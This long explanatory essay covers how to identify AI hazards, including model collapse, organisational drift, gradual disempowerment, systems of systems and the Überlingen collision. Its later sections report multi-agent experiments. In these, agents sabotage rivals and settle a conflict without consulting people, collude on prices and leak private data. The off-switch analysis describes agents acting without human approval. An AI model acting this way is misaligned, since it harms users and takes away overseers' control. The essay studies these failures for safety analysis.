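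*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds, in apparent contradiction, that collapse generally persists in mixed data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes this result as showing that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt progress. The conflicting findings largely concern two different questions, whether errors grow without limit over many generations and whether more data still brings the expected improvement. A model's errors can stop growing even when more data no longer improves it.

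Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Two teams looked at the same graph, in which an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One team called this collapse, and the other said the model had avoided it. Schaeffer and colleagues think a catastrophic decline is unlikely because developers filter their data and don't delete the internet after each model. They expect models to lose some rare material, which could particularly affect minority groups. Kazdan isn't neutral, having helped develop the theory in favour of accumulation, but the point about deletion is hard to dispute.

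Larger experiments give mixed results. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to three billion parameters. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same accuracy five to ten times faster than web text alone. Textbook-style material that a model wrote from scratch did worse, in a pattern that fits the theory of collapse. But the study covered only one round of training on synthetic data, so it did not test what happens when those models' output is used to train further models.

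By 2026 the argument had moved towards how developers use synthetic data. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) shows that, in a simple statistical model, mixing real and synthetic data causes strong collapse, while a two-stage training procedure avoids it. The survey *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still describes collapse as inevitable when models train on synthetic data alone, and reports that keeping enough real data prevents or limits it. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) argues that earlier formal analyses follow a single chain of models, whereas in practice thousands of models take data from the same web and add their output to it.

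On this evidence, a runaway collapse is avoidable and probably unlikely, but a gradual loss of rare material is a realistic hazard of unknown size. A developer who tests each new model on its average performance could miss this loss, because the average can hold steady while the model gets worse at unusual cases.

### Harm without a trigger

Harm from slow accumulation is visible only in the total. It requires no feedback loop or triggering event, and the steps need not affect one another. Adding 10% of the original amount 20 times triples that amount, whereas 20 rounds of a feedback loop with a gain of 1.1 multiply it by 6.7.

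Suppose the shop's refunds equal 5% of its sales, and managers review any change that would add more than half a percentage point. Over two years they approve 12 small changes, such as a longer window for regular customers and fewer questions about damaged goods. Each adds 0.3 points, so none needs a review, but together they raise refunds to 8.6% of sales. Every decision followed the rule, which compares each change only with the refund rate just before it, not the rate two years earlier.

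Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explains why such changes often tend in the same dangerous direction. He pictures an organisation's work as a space with three boundaries: bankruptcy, the most work staff will accept, and the limit of safe operation. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and workers save effort to avoid overload. Both pressures move the work towards the safety boundary. People are always trying slightly different ways of doing their jobs, and they tend to keep the ones that save time or money.

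Backup defences can hide this movement. Imagine three employees check every large refund. One of them skips the check on busy days, knowing that two others remain. Nothing goes wrong, so nobody finds out, and the other two start skipping checks for the same reason. Each shortcut is fairly safe as long as the others still check. Rasmussen argued that how far one person can safely cut back depends on which safeguards others have already dropped, which that person usually cannot see.

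An ordinary slip can then trigger the accident. Rasmussen argues that if an extra precaution had prevented that slip, another would very likely have caused the accident later. In his diagram of the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, overloaded lorries, too many passengers and equipment added at the shipyard had all reduced the ship's stability before the bow doors were left open.

He was sceptical of simply adding a safety margin, because people tend to adapt to the extra room and use it up. Safety campaigns counter the drift only while they continue. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it. The same drift could affect an AI company's safeguards.

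The evidence for drift comes mostly from looking back at disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl. Organisations that drifted and then corrected themselves do not appear in accident reports, so these cases cannot show how often drift ends badly. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces drift in a computer simulation, which shows that the theory is coherent but not that drift is common. Cost pressure can also push organisations towards safety when accidents are expensive and frequent enough for managers to notice them. The theory is most convincing where accidents are rare and shortcuts bring benefits every day.

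### Accumulated harm to a whole society

Some writers apply similar reasoning to existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could never recover. The usual scenarios involve an abrupt event, such as a superintelligent AI seizing control. Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive hypothesis in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) and proposes an accumulative one alongside it. Her argument has four steps:

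1. AI causes many harms that are serious but far from existential, and people usually classify them as ethical or social problems.
2. These harms accumulate and make one another worse, because the economy, politics and public information depend on each other.
3. As they do, society becomes less able to absorb shocks.
4. Past some critical threshold, a further disturbance sets off a collapse that people cannot reverse.

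Jedlička (2026) illustrates this in *Why do we need social singularity?* with a scenario that combines manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. None of these would have to threaten humanity by itself.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues make a related argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). People's influence over the economy, culture and the state depends partly on those systems needing human workers, audiences and citizens. As AI becomes better than human experts at more tasks, organisations have ordinary commercial and political reasons to use it instead of people. People then lose influence in each area, and losses in one area can speed up losses in another. For example, a government that depends less on its citizens' work may have less reason to listen to them. In their account,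 the process eventually becomes effectively irreversible, without requiring hostile AI or any single great advance in technology.

Kasirzadeh describes a society that breaks down, whereas in *Gradual Disempowerment* institutions may go on working very efficiently but no longer for people's benefit. A hazard list limited to signs of breakdown, such as power cuts or bank failures, would miss the second outcome.

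Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that both arguments include only feedback that makes things worse. Societies also push back, through politics, organised protest and conflict, yet in these scenarios they slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He thinks both arguments present technology as the force that drives history and people as bystanders. Borrowing an image from a history of warfare, he says that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

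This objection is about the loop's gain, which stays below 1 if every loss of influence provokes enough resistance. The process then fades. A defender of *Gradual Disempowerment* could answer that the process also weakens people's ability to resist. A strike, for instance, is powerful only while employers need the strikers. The outcome would then depend on whether people resist early enough. Neither side has measured how quickly influence is declining or how strongly people respond.

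Resistance would not necessarily make the future safe, either. Jedlička disputes that the path will be smooth more than he disputes the danger. He expects anticipation of very advanced AI could itself cause sudden social upheaval, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can cause a run on a healthy bank.

Another weakness of the accumulative hypothesis is that its critical threshold is unspecified. Almost any amount of harm is compatible with a threshold that society has not yet reached, so the hypothesis is very difficult to test. For now, both arguments are better as reasons to measure certain trends than as estimates of how likely a catastrophe is.

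### Whether a one-off review could list these harms

A single assessment before launch can identify some feedback loops if the analyst checks whether each output could return as an input. For the refund agent, customer reviews are an obvious route, and the shop could estimate the gain with an experiment. Suppose ten extra glowing reviews lead a test copy of the agent to grant four undeserved refunds, and half of such refunds lead to another glowing review. The gain is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the loop is weak. The shop would need to repeat the test whenever it changed the agent or displayed reviews more prominently, because either could raise the gain.

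The review would be less useful for a loop that passes through another company. Profnath could have tested its own program thoroughly without learning bordeebook's factor of 1.270589. But Profnath could still have asked what would happen if a rival's program responded to its prices, and added a maximum price as a precaution.

Reviewers can easily identify slow accumulation as a hazard, but they can't observe it in a single review because a trend needs at least two measurements. If the shop's refund rate normally varies by half a percentage point from month to month, a rise of 0.3 points won't stand out against last month's figure. After 12 such rises, the rate is 3.6 points above the launch figure, a difference that is hard to miss. The entry on the hazard list therefore needs a fixed starting value, a limit on the total change and a date for the next measurement.

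Reviewing products one at a time would not capture gradual disempowerment, because each product contributes so little to it. If 10,000 companies each use an agent to replace ten employees, each company's review will correctly report ten lost jobs, but the total of 100,000 will not appear in any of them. A company could list "people lose influence over the economy" as a hazard, but it would have no figure of its own to compare with a limit. Someone would have to add up the figures from all the companies.

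## Systems of systems and emergent behaviour as an engineering precedent

Nobody manages those 10,000 companies as one system, yet together they could change an economy. Engineers dealt with similar arrangements in computer networks, air defences and air traffic long before AI agents existed. They call them systems of systems, which are larger systems whose component systems have separate operators and managers. Their experience is relevant because they have had to look for hazards that no single owner could see.

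### Maier's two criteria

The usual definition comes from Maier (1998), in *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*. Mark Maier, an engineer at the Aerospace Corporation, proposed two tests:

- Operational independence: if somebody took the whole apart, each component system could still do useful work for its own users.
- Managerial independence: the component systems do in fact run separately, under owners who manage them at least partly for their own purposes.

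Engineers often credit Maier with five criteria for a system of systems. SEBoK's *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, a page in an online guide to systems engineering, lists geographic distribution, emergent behaviour and evolutionary development (the whole grows and changes piece by piece) among the five, but calls them all "characteristics (not criteria)". Maier rejected geographic distribution as a test. On his definition, an air defence network with one commander and one purchasing authority is an ordinary system even if it covers hundreds of square miles, while independently commanded weapons on a single warship can form a system of systems.

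The table applies all five characteristics to three AI cases:

| Characteristic | One company's agent team | Rival firms' trading agents | Robotaxi fleet and the city around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational independence | Little: the drafting agent needs the research agent's notes | Yes | Yes: taxis, buses and fire engines can run without each other |
| Managerial independence | No, except for the model's developer | Yes | Yes: a company, a transit agency and a fire department |
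| Evolutionary development | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Emergent behaviour | Possible | Possible | Yes, during the December 2025 blackout |
| Geographic distribution | Optional | Usual | Yes, within the city |

The last three rows barely separate the cases, which supports Maier's decision to rely on the first two.

The agent team is an ordinary system, however many agents it has, because the company can rewrite any of them or make one wait for another. But the company probably rents its language model from a developer that updates the model for its own reasons, so the model and the agents have separate managers but cannot work independently. Maier says systems that meet only one of his criteria are typically troubled. His example is the International Space Station, then in development, which could not stay in orbit without one Russian component. The organisation in charge of the station had limited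 influence over whether Russia delivered it.

Rival firms' agents meet both criteria. Maier would call their market a virtual system of systems, which has no central authority and no agreed purpose. If the firms traded on an exchange that set standards but could not force anyone to take part, it would be closer to what he calls a collaborative system. In a directed system, a central manager can order the components to serve the common purpose.

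Waymo's robotaxis form a system of systems together with the buses, traffic signals and fire crews. The fleet alone does not, because one company manages every car. Maier warns that people who mistake a collaborative system for a directed one will have less control than they believe. Emergency planners make this mistake if they expect robotaxis to follow orders like the city's own buses. During the blackout, San Francisco's dispatchers could only ask Waymo to move the stranded cars.

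### Unpredictable behaviour and overlooked behaviour

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole system that none of its parts has alone. A traffic jam is a simple example, since one car cannot be a jam. People often also call emergent behaviour unpredictable, which can mean either of two things.

Some behaviour is unpredictable in principle, because tiny differences grow until they determine the outcome. Suppose any error in an analyst's starting figures for a market of trading agents doubles with each round of trading. An error of one part in a million becomes as large as the figures themselves after 20 rounds, since 2²⁰ is about a million. To forecast ten rounds further, the analyst would need starting figures about 1,000 times as precise. Because no measurement is exact, every forecast of such a market eventually fails.

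Other behaviour surprises people only because nobody looked for it. Anyone who had read both systems' rules side by side could have predicted the double compensation for the lamp or the runaway price of the book about flies.

Better hazard identification can reduce only the second kind of surprise. It gets people to ask questions they could already answer, such as what happens when both systems do their jobs. In the imaginary market, nobody can work out the price after 50 rounds, however thorough the analysis. A limit on how far prices can move in a day would still help, because it doesn't require a forecast.

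Even then, an analyst can put "prices run away" on the list without knowing when it will happen. Hazard identification can therefore cover more than the word "emergent" tends to suggest. When an organisation calls an accident emergent, it is worth checking whether people could have foreseen it from what they already knew.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, and a DHL cargo Boeing was flying from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. All 71 died. The German accident investigation agency, the BFU, published its findings in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

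Both aircraft carried a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which detects nearby aircraft and instructs the crew to climb or descend if a collision threatens. When two aircraft have TCAS, the devices coordinate to instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend. A controller at the Swiss company Skyguide was also responsible for keeping the aircraft apart, but could not see the devices' instructions.

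SKYbrary, an online aviation safety library, explains that the devices' instructions came at about the same time as the controller's. He ordered the Tupolev to descend, while its TCAS instructed the crew to climb. One of the crew pointed out the instruction to climb, and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. They went on descending. The Boeing's crew also descended, as their own TCAS instructed. The possible combinations were:

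| | Boeing keeps its altitude | Boeing follows its TCAS and descends |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev follows the controller and descends | Tupolev passes below | Both descend and collide |
| Tupolev follows its TCAS and climbs | Tupolev passes above | The aircraft move apart |

Both aircraft had been flying at about 36,000 feet, and each had descended about 1,100 feet when they collided at 34,890 feet. If either had kept its altitude, the other would have passed below it with slightly more than the standard vertical separation of 1,000 feet. The controller's order and the devices could each have prevented the collision alone.

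The order also came late. AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008) reports that the controller gave it 44 seconds before impact but should have given it at least 90 seconds before. Skyguide's automatic conflict alert and main telephone line were out of service. Until two minutes before the accident, the controller was trying to reach the tower at Friedrichshafen on the reserve line. An earlier order might have separated the aircraft before either device gave an instruction, so the collision was a compound scenario as well as an interaction harm.

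The rules did not settle which instruction a crew should follow. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the BFU found the International Civil Aviation Organisation (ICAO) regulations ambiguous, and that national regulators and equipment manufacturers had interpreted them differently. It quotes the BFU's view that the design of TCAS allows only one procedure, which is to follow the device. An extract from the findings in *Investigation Report May 2004* gives the reasons: a crew that first checks with the controller may run out of time, and the system makes sense only if crews everywhere obey it.

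This hazard was foreseeable. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012) describes a near-collision over Japan in January 2001, when a trainee controller's instructions to one of two airliners conflicted with its TCAS. The two aircraft carried 677 people, and the pilots saw each other just in time. American rules already required crews to follow TCAS. An engineer could also have found the conflict on paper by drawing up the table above. But different organisations were responsible for the device, the airline's procedures, the controller's procedures and the international rules, and none of them had to consider every cell of the table.

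A clear rule reduces the hazard without removing it. Squawk7777 (2013), a user of a pilots' forum, reposted a summary of a Swiss investigation into a near-collision near Bern in June 2011. One crew began following its TCAS, then switched to the controller's instructions. The aircraft came within 50 feet of each other vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally.

### Searching the whole for hazards

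The US Department of Defense's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, includes a task for finding such conflicts, Task 209, "System-of-Systems Hazard Analysis". The contractor looks for hazards that exist only because the systems operate together. The contractor must treat people as part of the whole and trace each hazard to the interfaces, data and organisations involved.

For Überlingen, one entry could have read "crew receives opposite instructions from TCAS and the controller", with the cockpit as the interface and the airlines, Skyguide, the TCAS manufacturer and the regulators as the organisations. It would also have shown that none of these organisations could solve the problem for every crew on its own.

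Task 209 specifies what to deliver but leaves the choice of method to the contract. It is also optional. According to GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards, if a contract cites the standard without naming a task, only two sections of the standard are mandatory, and neither contains Task 209.

The current version of the standard is edition E, which dates from 2012 and was changed in September 2023. In the presentation *MIL-STD-882E*, Pentagon officials DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported that a working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard, and that an edition F was possible but still needed approval. An Air Force safety supplement of May 2026, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (Department of the Air Force, 2026), still refers to edition E.

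Robert Alexander and Tim Kelly, of the University of York, proposed a method that could support such an analysis in *Supporting systems of systems hazard analysis using multi-agent simulation* (2013). Their agents are simulated models of systems such as vehicles, and the method predates today's language models. It has four steps:

1. The analyst turns a description of the system of systems into a simulation, with an agent for each component system.
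2. The analyst lists ways in which each agent could deviate from its expected behaviour.
3. The software runs the simulation with many combinations of deviations, leaving out those that seem too improbable.
4. A machine-learning program searches the records for combinations that tend to precede accidents, and the analyst traces how each accident happened.

Alexander and Kelly tried their method on a case study and concluded that it had the potential to reveal hazards that traditional techniques would struggle to find. This cautious claim rests on the developers' own trial.

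A much simplified version of Überlingen shows why the approach is attractive. In this version, TCAS always instructs one aircraft to climb and the other to descend, while a controller who cannot see these instructions orders one aircraft, chosen at random, to descend. Half the time, he chooses the aircraft that TCAS has instructed to climb. If one crew in five follows the controller when the two conflict, both aircraft descend in 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of encounters, compared with none if every crew follows TCAS.

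The simulation produces the fatal combination, so the analyst does not have to guess it. But the analyst has to include a controller and allow crews to disobey their devices, because a simulation of the two devices alone would show them coordinating perfectly.

### Sorting AI risks by type of emergence

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, apply ideas about emergence to AI directly. The researchers, at a Fraunhofer institute in Berlin, use a classification that Jochen Fromm published in 2005. It depends largely on whether the whole influences its parts in return:

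| Type | Relation between whole and parts | Example | Relevance to interacting AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | The parts produce the whole, without feedback | A mechanical clock, or waves on water | Set aside |
| II | The whole also influences the parts | A nuclear chain reaction, if the feedback is unstable | Unstable feedback is a potential source of risk |
| III | Many feedback loops, or adaptation to a changed environment | Opinion bubbles on social media | A potential source of risk |
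| IV | Entirely new systems appear | Life and culture | Outside the study |

They also developed a diagram language called Agentology. Its structure diagrams use different symbols for deterministic programs, programs with unpredictable results, and people, and different lines for one-way information, two-way communication, and coordination through a shared environment. Process diagrams show the order of events, with dashed arrows for feedback.

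In one of their scenarios, an agency's software wrongly marks a welfare applicant as high-risk, and other agencies' agents adopt the label. The applicant then faces more checks, which uncover more irregularities and so seem to confirm the label. The agencies end up with a social scoring system that nobody designed.

Darius and colleagues compiled 17 risks from the literature and two scenarios and sorted them into seven groups. The risks include herding, tacit collusion and the collapse of a system because distrustful agents leave it. They do not estimate how often any of these could happen. They also acknowledge that Agentology has rules for drawing a system (a syntax) but no formal definition of what a drawing implies (a semantics), so an analyst cannot calculate from the diagram whether harm will follow. They leave prevention to future work.

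An analyst who sorted risks by feedback and searched only for loops could overlook the double compensation for the lamp and the basic conflict at Überlingen, since neither needed a feedback loop. Darius and colleagues set aside type I, the only type without feedback, because they associate it with deterministic or passive parts. Their list does include "Lack of System-Level Safety", which covers unsafe systems made of safe agents, but that heading gives an analyst little help in finding such systems.

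### Where the precedent fails for AI

Aviation had advantages that AI agents from different companies lack. Controllers knew which aircraft were in their airspace, the devices followed a common design, and an international body could write a rule for every airline.

Task 209 requires the contract to identify the systems that make up the whole. The shop could not supply such a list, because a customer's agent can start dealing with the shop without notice. Members of the internet also come and go freely, as Maier points out, but they follow the same protocols, and the major service providers can refuse traffic from those that don't.

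AI agents have no equivalent agreement about meaning. They can send each other text over the internet, and developers have published protocols for connecting them, but a common format does not determine what a message commits anyone to. Every crew understands "climb" the same way, but if the refund agent writes "we will sort this out for you", a customer's agent might record a promise to pay. This gap is serious because, in Maier's view, the interfaces are all there is to design in a system of highly independent parts.

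The members also change faster than an analyst can study them. If 20 companies each update their agents' models six times a year, the combination changes 120 times a year. It would change about ten times during a month-long analysis, so the results would be out of date before the analysis was finished. A simulation also goes out of date, whether its agents follow fixed rules or run on language models, unless somebody repeats it after each important update.

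No body has authority over all these agents in the way that aviation regulators have over airlines. A regulator would not be a complete solution, since ICAO existed in 2002 and its rules were still ambiguous. But ICAO had the power to correct the ambiguity once the BFU had identified it.

Maier advises designers with little authority to standardise a few things carefully and make cooperation worthwhile for each participant. The group behind the MPEG video standard, for example, specified how to decompress video but left the compression method open so companies could still compete on it. Companies with trading agents could similarly agree on how an agent identifies its owner and which messages are binding, while keeping their strategies private. Each would gain enforceable deals. Such a standard would prevent many misunderstandings, but it would not have stopped the two booksellers' programs,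 because they could already read each other's prices.

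## Harm from interaction among AI agents

The booksellers' programs could affect each other only by changing a price. Agents built on language models can also send messages, divide up work, copy each other's mistakes and lock each other out of a shared computer.

Two 2025 publications classify the resulting harms, one by the agents' goals and the other by the mechanism that produces the failure.

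### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues (2025) take the first approach in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. An agent's goal here is whatever somebody has instructed or trained it to achieve. The examples in the table are illustrations:

| Failure | Agents' goals | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Shared | The agents fail to work together, although all would gain from it | Two of the shop's agents each leave a complaint for the other, and nobody answers it |
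| Conflict | Different | The agents fail to cooperate and damage each other or bystanders | Customers' agents send the same claim thousands of times to get ahead in the queue |
| Collusion | Usually different | The agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete | Rival shops' agents all settle on the same high restocking fee |

The Überlingen collision was a case of miscoordination, because the controller and the two devices shared the goal of keeping the aircraft apart. Collusion is the easiest of the three to overlook, since the agents work together smoothly and would score well on a test that rewards cooperation.

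The runaway price of the book about flies doesn't fit neatly into any of the three failure modes. The sellers had different goals, but neither was trying to beat the other in a way that explains a price of $23 million. Hammond and colleagues cover such cases in a separate list of seven risk factors, one of which is destabilising dynamics.

### Six failure modes inside one organisation

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, looked at a narrower case in which one organisation controls all the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe six failure modes, each with an invented example:

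| Failure mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure: one agent's mistake passes down a chain | A forecasting agent reads 10.5K units on a chart as 105K. Other agents then order materials, rearrange the factory and book lorries |
| Communication failure: a message loses or changes its meaning | An agent that runs a power grid reports a substation as "stable". A publicity agent announces that power is back, demand surges and the substation fails |
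| Monoculture collapse: similar models share a weakness | Five fraud checks built on the same model all miss the same new scheme |
| Conformity bias: agents reinforce an error instead of checking it | A panel of agents adopts the first speaker's social media plan and ignores better sales channels |
| Deficient theory of mind: an agent fails to allow for what others know or will do | One agent orders stock for a surge in demand while another raises the price by 250%, which ends the surge |
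| Mixed motives: the agents' tasks pull against each other | A stock agent splits its orders into lots of $9,999 because a cash-flow agent has demanded approval for anything above $10,000 |

The two schemes overlap most clearly in the last row, where Reid and colleagues cite Hammond and colleagues and say that mixed motives can lead to miscoordination, conflict or collusion. Communication failure and deficient theory of mind are routes to miscoordination. The other three rows concern how errors spread or repeat, which has little to do with goals, so an analyst who asked only what each agent was trying to achieve could easily miss them.

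Those three are also easy to confuse with one another. Suppose three of the shop's agents approve a bad refund. If they would have made the same mistake without communicating, they share a weakness. If two of them changed their answers after reading the first one's opinion, the cause is conformity. If the second and third relied on the first one's output without examining the claim, the mistake cascaded. Keeping the agents apart until they have voted would remove the conformity but not the shared weakness.

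An analyst using a component-by-component worksheet would catch some of these harms. "Forecasting agent misreads a chart" is an ordinary failure mode, and a careful analyst could trace its effects to the factory and the lorries. The substation case is harder to catch because each agent used "stable" correctly for its own job. The stock and cash-flow agents both met their targets, so someone reviewing either one alone would have concluded that it had succeeded.

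Reid and colleagues focus more on unreliable agents than on deceptive ones and leave out agents that belong to different organisations. The Australian government department that supported their work has since published *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), which treats failures in how agents interact separately from failures in how organisations govern them.

### Experiments with teams that share a goal

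Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) provides the clearest experimental evidence of miscoordination. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the worse option, while the facts that only one agent knew favoured the better one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

Anthropic designed a task in which the facts needed to make the correct choice were divided among a group of AI agents. In 400 episodes per model, groups built on the Mythos 5 model chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups built on the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time, so testing each agent alone would not have revealed the problem. The groups had all the information they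 needed, so when they chose wrongly, either an agent must have failed to mention its fact or the others must have ignored it. The task was designed to mislead, and human groups also do badly on such tasks, so the low scores do not show how often agents fail at ordinary work.

Making agents trust each other more would help the hiring panel, but it would not be a safe remedy. In another of the experiments, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied, and more trust would harm that agent. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, but the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

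Identical agents also tend to make identical choices. In an early trial in which agents built a computer game together, 18 of 30 gave their branch of the code the same name. This did little damage, but the same tendency was more harmful when agents had to share a computer with limited capacity. They wrote programs that requested a turn up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the computer accepted 117 jobs. Asking more often is sensible for one agent, and it would probably have worked if the others had not done the same.

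It is less clear how much a team's structure matters. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents build a game over 12 hours, and told some of them to take specialised roles or follow a chief executive. These instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad. A team of 80 Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980 changes to the code but completed few of them. Teams of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents completed most of their changes, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Of the five models tested, only Sonnet 5 had agents that shared files and also completed most of their work.

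*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (December 2025) found that structure had much larger effects. It compared single agents with four team designs in 180 configurations. By the paper's measure, teams whose members worked separately amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a central coordinator. Central coordination improved results on a financial task by 81%, but on tasks where each step depended on the one before, every team design did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

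The two findings are compatible because Anthropic only told its agents to follow a hierarchy, whereas the other experiment built the structure into the software. The agents in the teams behind the 17.2 figure did not communicate, and their errors went through because nobody checked them, so the figure is also weaker evidence of interaction harm than it looks.

### Experiments with conflict and collusion

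Anthropic also gave three agents incompatible instructions. Each had to translate the same program into a different programming language, and none knew at the start that the others existed. Every model tested began to sabotage its rivals, for example by disabling their accounts or running software that repeatedly shut down their work.

Over 120 episodes per model, 98% of the Mythos 5 episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking the others out, or did not end within the four hours. Mythos 5 agents sometimes used force before making peace.

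A truce between agents may not be what the users wanted. In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents held a speed contest between the three languages, and the losers gave up their assigned jobs. The agent working in Rust had looked for a contest that would seem neutral but that Rust, a fast language, would probably win. People had caused the conflict by giving contradictory instructions, and the agents settled it without asking them. As with the broken lamp, someone could have found this hazard before switching anything on by reading the three instructions together.

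To study collusion, Anthropic used a Bertrand game, in which sellers offer the same product and buyers choose the cheapest. When sellers have identical costs, competition should push the price down to cost. Three to eight agents played, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

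The private agreements are clearly collusion. The matching prices are harder to interpret, because honest competitors with identical costs would also end up charging the same price. Matching prices suggest collusion only if they stay above cost, and Anthropic does not give the prices for those runs.

### Two weeks of hostile testing

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested six agents in a setting closer to ordinary use. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, and they had their own virtual machines, long-term memory, chat accounts and email. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to make them misbehave. The paper describes 11 cases of failure and reports at least ten significant security breaches.

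Most of these breaches involved one person and one agent. For example, an agent refused to reveal a social security number in an email, but disclosed it when the same person asked for the whole email. Testing that agent alone could have found this.

Two cases come closer to interaction harm. In one, a researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server in a document he could still edit. He later added "holidays" with special rules. When reminded of them, Ash tried to persuade other agents to shut down. It also sent another agent the link to the document without being asked, which gave the researcher a possible way to influence an agent he had not approached. In the other case, after the two weeks, a researcher posed as Ash's owner and had it send a false accusation against an invented person to its whole mailing list.

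Contact between agents also prevented harm. One agent warned another that a researcher was manipulating it, and the two agreed on a safety policy. Another agent refused every version of a request to broadcast malicious instructions to other agents.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, which takes only one example, and did not estimate how often they happen. People started most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely acted on their own initiative even when told to. The study therefore shows how a hostile person can use one agent to reach others, but gives little evidence of what agents would do to each other if left alone.

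### Agents that accept correction separately but not together

Safety researchers call an agent "corrigible" if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed why an agent that is uncertain what people want may have a reason to be corrigible. The agent can take its one possible action at once, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off.

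Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −8. Acting at once is worth 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits, the person approves the action when it is worth 10 and blocks it when it is worth −8, so waiting is worth (10 + 0) / 2 = 5. An agent that chooses the highest expected value will wait.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, asked whether this still holds with two agents and a person who sometimes makes mistakes. In their model, the person is more likely to choose a better option but never certain to. The agent's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how error-prone the person is. The agent waits only if

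|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

An agent will not ask if it is very sure of its estimate or doubts the person's judgement. When σ and β are both 1, the limit is 0.5. A person with a β of 1 chooses correctly between something worth 1 and something worth nothing about 73% of the time.

In their main example, two agents each control one advertising campaign at the same firm, under one marketing manager. Each agent estimates that its own campaign is worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget, and the result is worth 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. Each cell gives the outcome's expected value by agent 1's estimates, then by agent 2's:

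| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 cancels | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 cancels, agent 1 does best by waiting (0.49 against 0.48), and the same holds for agent 2 if agent 1 cancels. Each agent therefore passes a corrigibility test on its own. But if agent 2 waits, agent 1 does slightly better by launching (0.41 against 0.39), because waiting would give the manager a chance to run only agent 2's campaign, which agent 1 estimates would lose money. Once agent 1 launches, agent 2 also does better by launching (0.10 against 0.03). Both campaigns then start without approval, and no other pair of choices is stable. By their own estimates, both agents would have done better if both had waited.

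The margins are narrow, but the problem does not depend on 0.48 being close to the limit of 0.5. Under the paper's formulas, launching together remains a stable outcome whenever each agent values its own campaign at more than 0.3 and the other agent's campaign at the corresponding negative amount.

Agrawal and colleagues also prove that corrigibility carries over when the values of the two actions add up. A small departure from additivity is enough to prevent this. Suppose running both campaigns brings a bonus of 0.15. An agent that values its own campaign at 0.40 would wait if it were alone. If the other agent is going to launch, its own launch is worth 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55, which is above the limit, so it launches too. They report the same problem with several other ways of combining the values and consider the additive case the exception.

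The result depends on several other assumptions. The agents choose at the same time and cannot communicate, although each knows the other's estimates. They answer to one manager but can launch without permission. The manager must also sometimes make mistakes. If the manager always chose the best option, waiting would never be worse than launching for either agent, however the values combined. A firm could therefore reduce the problem by giving the manager better information, as well as by changing the agents.

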